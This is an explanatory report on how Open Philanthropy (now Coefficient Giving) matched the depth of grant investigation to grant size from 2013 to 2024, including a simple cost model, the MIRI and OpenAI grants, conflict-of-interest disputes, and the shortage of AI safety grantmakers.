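# How Open Philanthropy matches grant investigation to grant size

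## The funder and its first rule on investigation effort, 2013 to 2015

Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder and advisor that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (September 2011), Karnofsky introduced a branch of GiveWell's research that could consider any giving opportunity in any field, with at least $1 million from donors to spend. Most of the money since then has come from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's 2026 interview with Tuna, so it relies on the funder's employees to find and examine grants. The partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures took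 the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in June 2017, as Karnofsky reported in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017). By 2025 it was also working for other donors, which was the main reason for the new name, as Coefficient Giving explained in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

By September 2026 the organization had given away $7 billion, most of it from Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune, and was on track to give $2 billion that year (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). It has funded AI safety, meaning work to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, since 2015, and is by far the largest philanthropic funder in that field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, puts its AI safety grants in 2025 at about $400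 million, against $60 million for the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy. An AI safety group that Coefficient Giving turns down will struggle to find the same money elsewhere, so it matters a good deal how closely the staff examine a proposal before they decide.

### What a grant investigation consists of

A grant investigation is how a funder decides whether a grant is worth making. One staff member, the grant investigator, leads it and argues the case internally. The funder, Coefficient Giving, describes its current procedure in *Grantmaking Process*. The investigator usually finds the potential grantee, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree that the idea is worth more of everyone's time, they sign off on "strong interest" and the fuller investigation begins. The investigator asks what work the applicant wants to do, why it would matter,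 what difficulties the applicant expects, and what the applicant would do with a larger or smaller sum. A longer write-up then goes to the investigator's manager and senior leadership, who decide whether to recommend the grant, a step called "conditional approval".

Legal checks and payment follow conditional approval and almost never change the outcome. Open Philanthropy has paid more than 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approved. Nearly all the substantive scrutiny therefore happens earlier, in the investigator's conversations and reading and in the internal debate over the write-up.

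In 2011, the plan was to investigate every grant in detail before making it. Under the process Karnofsky described in *GiveWell Labs*, staff would rank proposals, investigate the most promising ones, and try to fund only those that proved outstanding. They would talk at length with applicants and others in their field, especially funders who had backed the applicants or chosen not to. They would also make site visits and review budgets and technical reports where these applied. This was feasible with $1 million to spend, but much less so once the staff were helping to give away a large fortune.

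### The rule of June 2013

Karnofsky (2013) first set out a different approach in *Near-Term Grantmaking*. GiveWell and Good Ventures expected it to be a long time before they could issue major recommendations, but they wanted to make some grants in the meantime. Karnofsky gave three reasons for making them. Some grants would teach the staff something, for instance by improving access to an organization they wanted to understand. Others would be unusually strong opportunities. The third reason was to be what he called a good citizen among funders, which included not hiding interest in a project in the hope that someone else would fund it.

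He then wrote that the level of investigation, follow-up and public discussion for each grant should be conceptually "proportional" to its size. His example was a $50,000 grant to Millions Saved, part of the funder's work on the history of philanthropy. It was too small to justify the intensive study that GiveWell gave its top charities. A grant in the millions would normally get serious investigation, but it would also have to meet a much higher standard. The staff would not take on a major investigation unless the opportunity looked outstanding or fitted what they wanted to learn.

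Karnofsky judged the $50,000 small relative to the total he hoped the funder would eventually direct, so what counted as small depended on how large that total was. A grant that deserved close study in 2013 might not deserve it from a funder with ten times as much money. He also said that a grant in the millions would need serious investigation and would "accordingly" have to clear a higher bar, so he was already expecting grants to justify the effort of investigating them.

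In *Deep Investigations of New Causes* (October 2013), Karnofsky proposed moving away from the organization's "historical insistence on deeply investigating all grants before they're given". The organization had too few staff for its work and more money available than it was using. Fifty exploratory projects at $100,000 each would cost $5 million, less than 1% of what Good Ventures expected to give over its lifetime. He thought the money would be well spent if those projects taught the staff anything or helped the grantees prepare to use larger sums.

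He expected many of them to lead nowhere, and he reserved the right to stop following up on any grant that was not teaching the staff enough. But if a small grant raised an important question, they might open an in-depth investigation after the money had gone out. In these cases the grant partly replaces the investigation: the funder pays to see what happens instead of paying staff to predict it. (Hits-based giving, the later policy of funding many likely failures for the sake of a few great successes, gave the funder a further reason to accept uncertain grants.)

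### Scarce time and seed grants

Two years later, Karnofsky (2015) explained the economics behind the practice in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3*. The funder's scarcest resource was staff time rather than money, which favored large grants for two reasons. If every grant takes the same amount of checking, a given staff can give away more by making fewer, larger grants. If the budget is fixed instead, making fewer grants leaves more attention for each.

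For a new team with little track record, however, Karnofsky thought that $100,000 to $250,000 was often enough. A grant of that size would encourage the team to plan and raise funds seriously, improve its chances with other donors, and pay a few people for a year or two, by which time there would be some results to assess. He hesitated to give more without a reasonable sense of the team's record, since a larger sum might push it to build capacity too early. So most of the early grants were either major grants, which got a lot of investigation time, or seed grants, which got much less.

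The staff also assessed different things depending on the size of the grant. For a seed grant, they wanted to be excited about the idea or the people, but not necessarily both, because either is very hard to judge with confidence. For the largest grants, they tried to evaluate both. Karnofsky had often been advised to back the best people and trust them to work out the ideas, as start-up investors often do, but he gave ideas somewhat more weight than that. Investors agree that the goal is profit, whereas an outstanding leader in a low-impact cause can achieve all her own goals and still be a poor use of a donor's money.

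Many funders have applicants write long accounts of their plans and weaknesses. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote up the case for each grant themselves, from conversations and existing documents, to control quality and spare the grantees the work. This added to the workload of staff, whose time was in shortest supply, and made it more tempting to investigate small grants lightly.

### What "proportional" can and cannot mean

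Karnofsky probably did not mean that a grant a hundred times larger should get a hundred times the hours, since he put "proportional" in quotation marks and qualified it with "conceptually". A small model with invented numbers shows what a sensible funder would do instead. It is not Open Philanthropy's formula.

Suppose that h hours of study on a grant of S dollars let the funder drop, shrink or improve the grant, and that this is worth

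S·a·h/(h + k)

dollars. Here a is the largest share of the grant's value that study could ever add, and k is the number of hours that gets the funder halfway there. Each hour costs c dollars. One more hour adds S·a·k/(h + k)², which shrinks as the hours pile up, and the funder should stop when that gain has fallen to c. The best number of hours is therefore

h = √(S·a·k/c) − k

or zero if this is negative. With a = 0.1, k = 20 hours and c = $1,000, the results are as follows.

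| Grant size | Best hours of detailed study | Hours per $1 million granted |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 or less | 0 | 0 |
| $500,000 | 12 | 23 |
| $5 million | 80 | 16 |
| $50 million | 296 | 6 |

On a grant the size of the one to Millions Saved, the first hour of study would add about $240 of value and cost $1,000. Karnofsky's refusal to study it intensively looks right under these numbers. At the other end, literal proportionality would turn the 12 hours at $500,000 into nearly 1,200 hours at $50 million, about four times the best figure. Effort should rise with size, but more slowly than size. (There is an exception just above the cutoff. Between $200,000 and $800,000 the best hours rise faster than the grant does, because they start from zero.)

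The cutoff is c·k/a, so it moves with every one of the assumptions:

- If an hour costs $4,000 instead of $1,000, detailed study pays only above $800,000, and the best effort on a $5 million grant drops from 80 hours to 30.
- If the investigator already knows the grantee well, so that study can add at most 2% of the grant's value, the cutoff is $1 million and the $5 million grant deserves about 25 hours.
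- If learning is slow and k is 80 hours, the cutoff is again $800,000, but the $5 million grant now deserves 120 hours. Slow learning is a reason to skip small investigations and lengthen big ones.

The weakest assumption is probably that *a* stays the same at every grant size. A large grant often goes to a group that has already received a seed grant, so the funder has already done part of the investigation by watching how the group used the first grant. The model also leaves out what the funder learns from a small grant that helps with the next one, which was half the reason for making small grants in 2013.

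The nearest thing to evidence on the cost of an hour is an estimate by Vipul Naik. A reader supplied it in answer to *What's the median amount a grantmaker gives per year?* (Raemon, 2019). Naik divided the annual grants of three foundations by their total staff hours, at 2,000 hours per employee, and got roughly $1,000 to $3,000 granted per hour. Open Philanthropy, with about 20 staff and $50 million to $100 million of grants in 2016, granted $1,250 to $2,500 per hour. The Gates Foundation, with about 1,500 staff and $4.2 billion of grants, granted $1,400, and the Laura and John Arnold Foundation granted $1,850.

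These figures measure money moved per hour, not the cost of an hour. When an investigator spends an extra hour on one grant and delays another, the funder still has the money for the second grant. The loss is the harm done by the delay plus the investigator's pay. For 2016, then, $1,000 may well be too high an estimate of an hour's cost, and a lower estimate would favor more investigation.

### Charity Entrepreneurship's complaint

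Some grantees think that funders' effort rises far too slowly with grant size. Charity Entrepreneurship, a British charity that helps people start new charities, wrote in *Different Levels of Vetting Based on Grant Size* (2022) that it had recently received two grants, one of 150,000 and one of 1.5 million, and that the larger had involved only about 1.5 times as much vetting. It did not name the funder or funders, so the case is not direct evidence about Open Philanthropy. Charity Entrepreneurship also has an interest in the matter, since it works with small projects and hoped that a change in vetting would let more of them start.

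To show how far practice was from proportionality, Charity Entrepreneurship supposed that a $5,000 grant should get one hour of vetting. A $50 million grant would then get 10,000 hours, or almost five years of one person's work. The charity did not consider this absurd, pointing out that GiveWell had about 40 staff and moved about $500 million a year, or one staff hour for every $7,000. Still, it settled on a scale of five times the vetting for ten times the money, reasoning that some tasks take the same time for any grant and that extra vetting eventually stops being useful. On that scale, the $50 million grant would get 625 hours, about four months of full-time work.

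This is closer to the model than it looks, because the model's best effort rises about 25-fold between $500,000 and $50 million, the same as two fivefold increases. Other values of a, k and c would not give this match. GiveWell's practice fits the model badly. Charity Entrepreneurship's table divides those staff hours among 18 organizations, which gives each one 4,000 hours for an average of $28 million, where the model would give about 220. Either GiveWell studies far too much, which few people believe, or study can add much more than 10% to the value of a grant when charities differ greatly and good evidence exists.

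Diminishing returns only partly answer the complaint. They explain why a grant ten times larger should not get ten times the vetting, but not why it should get only 1.5 times as much. In the model, a tenfold increase in size always calls for at least √10, or about 3.2, times the hours, whatever the values of a, k and c. The ratio can be lower if the returns to study diminish more sharply. If the gain is S·a·(1 − e^(−h/k)), for example, each tenfold rise in size adds a constant number of hours, and a ratio of 1.5 becomes possible. But this happens only when the smaller grant is already a hundred times the size at which study becomes worthwhile, which is hard to believe of a grant of 150,000.

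Fixed work is a better explanation. Suppose both grants needed the same 70 hours of reading, introductions and legal checks. If the sums are in dollars, the model adds no detailed study for the smaller grant and about 35 hours for the larger. The totals are then 70 and 105 hours, a ratio of 1.5. But the 70 hours is an assumption, and funders may not spend that long on routine work for a grant of that size. If a funder does, it might be better to cut routine work for small grants than to add study for large ones.

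The remaining explanation is that an hour of staff time is worth more at a rich funder than at a poor one. Charity Entrepreneurship also accepted that full-time grantmakers with large budgets have more valuable things to do with their time. A $5 million grant is the whole year's work for one funder and a minor item for another. Light vetting therefore makes sense for the richer funder, given the staff it has, but that staff may still be too small, and a funder with money to spare can hire. The amount Open Philanthropy directs per staff hour has risen, which should worry a critic. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, by then as Coefficient Giving (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), and Coefficient Giving's *Our History* gives a staff of more than 150. By Naik's method, that is about $3,300 per staff hour, compared with at most $2,500 in 2016.

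## Trusted grantmakers, high-risk grants and lighter approval, 2016 to 2019

Open Philanthropy expected to finish investigating more than $100 million worth of grants in 2016, up from less than $20 million the year before. It planned to keep recommending grants at that pace, according to its *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. Karnofsky and Tuna both had to approve each recommendation, but they could not know every field well. They came to rely more on people who knew the field in question, so the depth of an investigation now depended on who recommended the grant as well as on its size.

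### How trust entered the process

Helen Toner, who managed the grantmaking process, described it in 2016 in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. The steps were much the same as today's. The investigator's first questions included when the grantee needed a decision and who else might fund the work. Sign-off for "strong interest" came early so that applicants would not spend a lot of time arguing for a grant that senior staff did not want.

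In an earlier version of Open Philanthropy's post, final approval required both Tuna and Karnofsky to agree. A later revision changed this to senior program staff, members of the leadership team, or both. Sometimes another colleague with no formal say questioned the case intensively. How closely senior staff were involved depended on the focus area, the size of the grant and the trust they had built with the investigator. Toner hoped that senior staff would eventually do little more than check a claim or two. She also said that the more Open Philanthropy trusted an investigator, the less investigation it generally needed.

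Under this process, two grants of $2 million could get quite different scrutiny if one came from a new program officer and the other from someone with a long record. The second grant might rest on as much knowledge as the first, because a specialist such as Chloe Cockburn in criminal justice reform or Lewis Bollard in farm animal welfare already knew the main organizations, arguments and funders before a proposal arrived. The hours spent on a single grant therefore don't include all the work behind it.

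Staff still spent more time on larger grants and were more willing to ask those grantees for documents. Toner mentioned rough working guidelines that called for more investigation of "larger and higher-stakes" grants. The public version she linked to does not turn up in searches, so it is unclear whether it contained dollar thresholds. In its later advice to applicants, the closest substitute, Open Philanthropy promises more depth for grants that are larger or likely to need more staff involvement, but gives no figures. "Higher-stakes" is an important addition to the 2013 idea of effort proportional to size, because a $50,000 grant for a campaign on a bitterly contested policy could do more damage than $500,000 for laboratory equipment.

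### The 50/40/10 rule

In March 2017 Toner added an update that turned this trust into a rule for each program officer's whole portfolio. In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) described the rule as an experiment. If the percentages refer to dollars, the rule works out as follows for a program officer with $10 million to give.

| Part of the portfolio | What senior staff must think |
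|---|---|
| At least $5 million | They understand the case for each grant and agree with it |
| Up to $4 million | They are not persuaded, but could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more |
| Up to $1 million | They need not see the case at all, provided the grant passes basic checks for risk to the funder |

Suppose the officer recommends one grant of $5 million, one of $2.5 million, one of $1.5 million and ten of $100,000. Senior staff have to be convinced of the first and find the next two plausible. The ten small grants can go through as discretionary grants, which skip most of the approval process, but they account for only 10% of the money.

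The rule doesn't set dollar thresholds directly, but they follow from the size of the portfolio. In this portfolio, a grant of more than $1 million cannot be discretionary, and a grant of more than $5 million cannot go ahead unless senior staff are actually persuaded. These limits grow with the portfolio, so an officer with $100 million could in principle make a $10 million discretionary grant, unless a separate cap prevented it.

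In practice, the discretionary grants that Open Philanthropy published were much smaller. It first called them "no-process" grants, and the aim was to make small, low-risk grants quickly on one person's judgment. One gave $37,000 to ReFrame Mentorship, which trained social justice organizers in communications. Open Philanthropy said Cockburn could recommend it without writing up her reasoning, discussing it with the team or reviewing a public page about it. She used the same process for a $200,000 grant to the Civil Rights Corps, intended to pay for a senior litigator on bail cases. In AI safety, Daniel Dewey used it to renew support for AI Impacts, a group studying strategic questions about advanced AI, with $100,000 over two years.

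A discretionary grant could also go to a group that Open Philanthropy had already investigated fully. Before granting $500,000 to Global Animal Partnership, a farm animal welfare group, in 2016, Open Philanthropy held several conversations and asked the group for budgets at $300,000, $500,000 and $1 million. In February 2017 the group got another $200,000 to hire a senior staff member, and Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that discretionary grant in one paragraph. Bollard already knew the group, so he would probably have learned little from more budget proposals.

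### Why accept so many likely failures?

Karnofsky made the case for hits-based giving in April 2016. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with another $1 million grant that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. The two have the same expected value, and he regarded them as equally promising. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible success was large enough.

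He also thought the best philanthropy would often look like the second grant. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. Another was Katharine McCormick, who by one account was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Foundations are freer than governments or investors to try such projects because they don't need a profit or wide public approval.

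A funder looking for hits cannot insist on strong evidence beforehand. Producing good evidence usually takes sustained, well-funded work, so a funder that requires it will mostly back ideas others have already explored. Research and policy advocacy are also hard to test in ways that predict success.

But Karnofsky did not think an exciting idea was enough, because a funder needs deep knowledge of the field to tell a neglected opportunity from a bad one. If a project looks promising on a quick reading, other funders have probably seen it too. Either they will pay for it anyway, in which case the grant adds little, or they have turned it down, perhaps for good reasons. Karnofsky also wanted staff to consider how much harm a project could do if it was misguided, and to work harder at finding counterarguments when the potential harm was greater, whatever the size of the grant.

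Hits-based giving needs good judgment at the start more than ordinary giving does, because a careless funder and a careful one can have similar results for years. Suppose a funder makes ten grants and believes that each has a 10% chance of great success. If the funder is right, there is still a 35% chance that all ten will fail. If the true chance of success is only 2%, the grants are worth a fifth of what the funder thought, and the chance that all ten will fail is 82%. Ten straight failures are therefore only about 2.3 times as likely at the lower figure as at the higher one.

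Karnofsky put much of that effort into choosing fields and people. In 2017 he contrasted three ways for a donor to delegate: judging each project, deferring to trusted people, or setting up a formal process with criteria and reviewers. He thought judging each project tempts program officers to recommend whatever they can easily justify, and formal processes reward applicants who learn to write for the reviewers. He thought deferring to people suited hits-based giving best, although he considered people very hard to evaluate without working with them for a long time.

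So the questions about individual grants continued, partly as a test of the person answering them. Senior staff discussed strategy in detail with candidates for program officer jobs, then asked questions about their write-ups to see whether they and the candidates understood each other. By 2019 the funder's internal guidance also called for investigators to give the best argument that a grant would achieve nothing, and to explain why that argument was not decisive. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) reported that the funder encouraged investigators to make numerical predictions, which it used when considering renewals.

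Levine's guidance also favored fewer, bigger grants. Staff might find or create one organization that could assess five people doing similar work in five states, and give it a single large grant instead of funding each person separately. This moves much of the checking from the funder to the organization. Investigators also sometimes asked applicants what they would do with twice the money, and Levine thought this often led to a much better grant.

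Follow-up also became lighter. Morgan Davis explained in 2018 that staff had at first expected to review each grant's performance in depth, but that hits-based giving made them less interested in holding grantees to account for every plan. Open Philanthropy settled on informal calls with grantees about every six months.

### Shorter public explanations

Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy published a detailed account of most grants. That month, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that it no longer did so for every grant. Its reasoning had become harder to explain. Two blog posts on the case for working on AI risk had taken more than 70 hours of his own time, and they gave only a broad outline. Publishing plans could also help a grantee's opponents. Because other staff now wrote the public pages separately from the internal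 write-ups, each page also took extra work.

In a 2017 update, Toner connected the new policy to grant size. Open Philanthropy would put basic information about almost all grants in its database, and was more likely to write at length about those that were large, controversial or interesting. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it makes a short page poor evidence of a short investigation, because the program officer might have written a long internal case that nobody outside the organization saw.

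### Heavy review of a $500,000 grant

Two AI grants from this period do have long public pages, and together they don't fit the size rule well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, did highly theoretical research meant to make advanced AI safe. In 2016 it received a one-year, $500,000 grant, its largest up to then (MIRI 2016).

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate and set up an unusually extensive review. MIRI submitted five papers or results it considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors reviewed each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The advisors and staff then met for a whole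 day.

Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for one paper. Judging by the advisors' discussion, the total output was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

The staff spent a lot of time on a $500,000 grant partly because the decision was worth up to $3 million. They were also considering about $1.5 million a year for two years, which they turned down because of the review. Under the simple model of diminishing returns, with its invented numbers, even a $3 million grant would justify only 57 hours, and Dewey alone spent nearly twice that. But the staff were also learning about a new field in which they expected to make many more grants, and what they learned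 about MIRI's research could help them judge other proposals.

The review still left them uncertain. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. Paul Christiano, the advisor who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. This uncertainty was one reason for making a grant at all, along with the hope that MIRI would bring more researchers into the field, its early work in explaining the problem, and the time its senior staff had given to the review. Heavy investigation can be a considerable burden on a small applicant, and MIRI had spent several times as much effort on the review as charities usually did when GiveWell paid them to take part in one.

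Open Philanthropy's next two grants were larger. In 2017 it renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the annual amount it had refused in 2016. In 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years, this time on the recommendation of a committee. Open Philanthropy saw the basic advantages and drawbacks of the 2019 grant much as it had in its earlier write-ups. The effort put into the 2016 review looks less excessive when spread over all three grants.

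### A $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. The grant was 60 times the size of its 2016 grant to MIRI. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance, and the case for the grant depended mainly on that partnership. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and it wanted to be close enough to influence the organization and learn from it.

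The published description of the investigation is two sentences long. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this much larger grant. Staff then visited OpenAI's office and talked to its leaders, other AI labs and safety groups, and Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. The page lists neither staff hours nor commissioned reviews. Open Philanthropy said it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking on why the grant was so large.

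This does not prove that OpenAI got less scrutiny than MIRI. Outside professors can assess a mathematical paper, but they would have been less able to judge the value of a board seat. Open Philanthropy also expected to do much of the work after making the grant. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, or roughly 150 times over three years, while an ordinary grantee would get about six calls. Still, the published review was less thorough for OpenAI, which received the largest grant, than for MIRI.

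The page also disclosed close personal ties. Christiano and Dario Amodei were OpenAI researchers and technical advisors to Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, was one of the two people who signed off on Open Philanthropy's grants. The belief that OpenAI was one of the two most important AI organizations to work with rested largely on the technical advisors' views, and the page does not separate Christiano's and Amodei's views from the other advisors' views. The staff had been more careful with MIRI, asking for recent papers partly to avoid work on which Christiano might have collaborated.

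### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Critics have objected that Open Philanthropy, unlike some foundations, did not require employees with a conflict of interest to withdraw from the decision. They also point out that both Amodeis rose to vice-president level at OpenAI and then left to co-found the AI company Anthropic, whose early investors included Moskovitz. These facts show how closely the funder's leaders were tied to the people they were funding, though not that the grant was a favor. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such relationships by default and began disclosing them only internally, a change Naik discussed in a post that month.

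Karnofsky had given his answer a year before the OpenAI grant, in his case for hits-based giving. He argued that if a few projects account for most of the good a funder does, missing even one greatly reduces that good. His friends included some of the people whose judgment he valued most, and a rule against taking their advice or funding their work might exclude the best ideas. He proposed instead that staff tell decision-makers about their relationships, look hard for opposing views, and consult colleagues without such ties. He also expected good high-risk grants to look overconfident and poorly informed to many outsiders.

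The argument about lost ideas is a good reason to listen to friends and consider funding them. It is a much weaker reason to let someone with close ties approve the grant, since he could give advice and leave the decision to someone else. Withdrawing from the decision would have had a drawback in this case, because Karnofsky was to carry out the partnership himself and Tuna was the only other person who signed off on grants. An outside reviewer with access to the internal case for the grant could have reduced the problem without excluding anyone's advice. Open Philanthropy had commissioned eight outside reviewers for its $500,000 grant to MIRI.

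Karnofsky's warning about appearances has a similar weakness. A brilliant but unpopular grant may look careless from outside, which makes it hard to distinguish from one that is careless, and the public had less information to judge by after the changes of 2016 and 2017. Karnofsky acknowledged part of the danger in June 2017, when he wrote that deferring to people leaves room for decisions based on relationships rather than merit. He proposed that senior staff keep questioning program officers about a good share of their grants. This works when the senior staff are more detached than the program officer, but one of the two senior staff on the OpenAI grant was not.

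## A shortage of grantmakers and its effect on investigation, 2020 to 2024

In the early 2020s, Open Philanthropy had too few staff to closely investigate the AI safety grants it wanted to make. Its funding to grow the community of people working on long-term risks rose from about $26 million in 2020 to about $60 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy (2022) reported that the team in charge hoped to double this funding several more times if it could hire strong grantmakers. Meanwhile, the funder lost nearly everyone who investigated its technical AI safety grants.

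### How long applicants waited

Around 2024, Open Philanthropy told applicants that a typical investigation took one to three months and required two to ten hours of their time. It could take a week or less if the grant was small, the project was urgent, or the staff knew the organization well. Larger or more complicated grants could take six to nine months or longer.

Small size, a familiar group or urgency was enough on its own to speed up a grant, so a large grant to a familiar group could in principle go through faster than a small one to strangers. Staff have less to gain from further study of a small grant or a familiar group, but an urgent proposal may deserve as much study as any other and not get it. Open Philanthropy gave no figures for its staff's hours, and they can't be inferred from applicants' hours, since ten hours of an applicant's time could go with 20 hours of staff work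 or 200.

After an investigation ended, the wait for payment depended more on the grantee's legal form than on the size of the grant. Senior staff usually took no more than two weeks to decide on a grant. In 2023 the median time from the start of formal approval to payment was 23 days for individuals, 25 for American nonprofits, 47 for international grants and 52 for universities. A professor asking for $20,000 might wait a week for the investigation and then more than seven weeks for formal approval and payment.

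Some teams paid applicants they had turned down. Under Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy*, an applicant who had given the staff a significant amount of time could get up to $2,500 for the first two to ten hours and up to $250 for each hour after that. Someone who spent 30 hours on a failed proposal could get up to $7,500. Payment was at the funder's discretion, but the policy gave staff a reason to turn down weak proposals early, because a longer investigation could mean a larger payment to a rejected applicant.

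### One full-time grantmaker for technical AI safety

According to *New roles on my team* (Cotra, 2023), by 2020 or 2021 Nick Beckstead ran a small technical AI safety team that included Daniel Dewey, from the MIRI review, and Catherine Olsson. All three left for other roles in 2021. For a while Karnofsky handled the bigger grants himself, such as those to Redwood Research, and Asya Bergal handled the smaller ones.

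Ajeya Cotra, until then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, took over in late 2022. She spent her first months on applicants who had lost funding when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX shut down a large AI safety donor. In September 2023 she was still the only person working full-time on technical AI safety grants, according to Bergal's answers in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2023).

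Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in technical AI safety grants in 2022, and she had recommended a similar amount in 2023 by October. Both figures were considerably higher than in the several years before, when more people worked on the program. If she worked 1,600 hours between January and October 2023, she recommended about $16,000 in grants per hour, or $1 million every 64 hours. That is more than the 25 hours of detailed study a $1 million grant would get under the simple model of best effort, but her 64 hours also had to cover hiring, planning and every proposal she rejected.

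When Open Philanthropy (2023) advertised more than 20 jobs that September, it admitted that the shortage had led staff to turn down promising proposals they had no time to investigate, and that staff were probably misallocating tens of millions of dollars in ways that more hours of work could reveal and correct.

The advertisement included a simple way to value an investigation. Suppose the staff think a $200,000 grant is about as good as the last grant they would be willing to make, and an investigation correctly shows that it would achieve almost nothing. The investigation has then saved the funder $200,000. If one in ten grants is worthless and nobody knows beforehand which, investigating each of them is worth $20,000 on average, or $500 an hour for a 40-hour investigation. The value is lower if the investigator sometimes rejects a good project by mistake.

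In Cotra, Hazell and colleagues (2023), *AMA*, a public question session with staff, Luke Muehlhauser explained why the funder had not hired sooner. He had led its AI governance grantmaking since about 2019. His strategy had kept changing, so he was reluctant to hire people for jobs that might soon disappear. He now thought this was a mistake and wished he had started expanding the team by 2021. On the technical side, it had been hard to find qualified people who preferred grantmaking to research.

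Open Philanthropy then hired more staff. Berger (2024) reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that its total staff had more than doubled in two years to about 110, and that its work on catastrophic risks grew more in staff than in grants in 2023. The shortage continued after Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, when an employee was still recruiting under the title *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

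A critic complained that Open Philanthropy had given technical AI safety surprisingly little support, with perhaps one full-time grantmaker. Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a new team for these grants, largely agreed. He wrote that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held the program back too much over the previous year or two, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. But when the staff looked for projects they were missing, they were somewhat surprised to find so few "excellent, shovel-ready" ones.

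If good projects really were that scarce, more investigators would not have led to many more good grants right away. But a shortage of investigators may itself leave fewer projects ready to fund, because Open Philanthropy's investigators help applicants develop their proposals. The staff may also have missed many good projects. Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy and chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, estimated that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs. One of the fund's managers considered some of the projects it could not afford to be among the best he had seen. Bergal guessed that these were mostly in technical AI safety, where Open Philanthropy had no open call for applications.

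### Small grants and the fixed cost of a decision

Some of the work on a grant takes the same time regardless of the grant's size. If that work takes ten hours, a grantmaker handling a $20,000 grant moves $2,000 an hour, an eighth of what Cotra was moving in 2023. An overworked grantmaker therefore has good reason to leave such grants to someone else.

The Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker, made about 250 grants worth about $10 million in 2022, an average of $40,000. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, thought that Open Philanthropy did not have the staff to make these grants itself. He put the fund's staff at about 1.5 full-time workers, and guessed that Open Philanthropy's community-building team had seven or eight and made 350 to 450 grants a year. At 2,000 hours per worker a year, this comes to about 12 hours per grant at the fund and nearly 40 at Open Philanthropy.

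Linch Zhang, another manager, guessed that Open Philanthropy's grants were 10 to 20 times larger. If so, Open Philanthropy spent about three times as long on each grant for at least ten times the money. Both figures rest on outsiders' guesses, and Zhang's guess includes teams that Habryka's leaves out. The fund's 12 hours are also a poor standard for other funders, because the fund was badly understaffed too and took about two months on average to answer applicants.

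Applicants noticed the preference for large grants. Austin Chen of Manifund, a website where projects raise money in public, had assumed that Open Philanthropy mostly funded projects that wanted $100,000 or more. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy then told him that it was about to recommend $5,000 for the research group Arb to write an overview of AI safety in 2024. Putz said his team made many grants under $100,000, far more than the funder's other teams. The team aimed to decide most applications within three months and warned anyone asking for more than $500,000 to expect a wait of at least three months. Putz thought a decision on a project like Arb's would have taken much less time.

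So fixed costs did not rule out even very small grants. But Arb had not applied. It had already raised about $10,000 elsewhere, and Open Philanthropy came across the project in a post by Chen. A grant found this way takes almost no effort from the recipient, and perhaps very little from the funder, but it depends on a staff member happening to read about the project. This case does not show that a stranger asking for $5,000 would usually be considered, and people who share Chen's assumption will not ask.

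Chen also described a five-month wait for a $90,000 grant from another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in a year when it was changing its process, so the delay is not evidence that Open Philanthropy was slow. His group had asked for up to $1.2 million, which points to a practical difficulty with matching investigation to grant size, because a funder has to decide how thoroughly to investigate before it knows how much it will give.

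### Ranking old grants

Open Philanthropy paused most new funding for long-term risks in November 2022, after FTX collapsed and a fall in Meta's share price reduced Moskovitz's fortune. To decide what Open Philanthropy could still afford, its staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in this area over the previous 18 months, along with some by funders associated with FTX. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky 2023) explains that one grant should rank above another if the staff would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Team leaders ranked their own teams' grants, using rough estimates of impact and a lot of intuition, and Karnofsky merged the lists.

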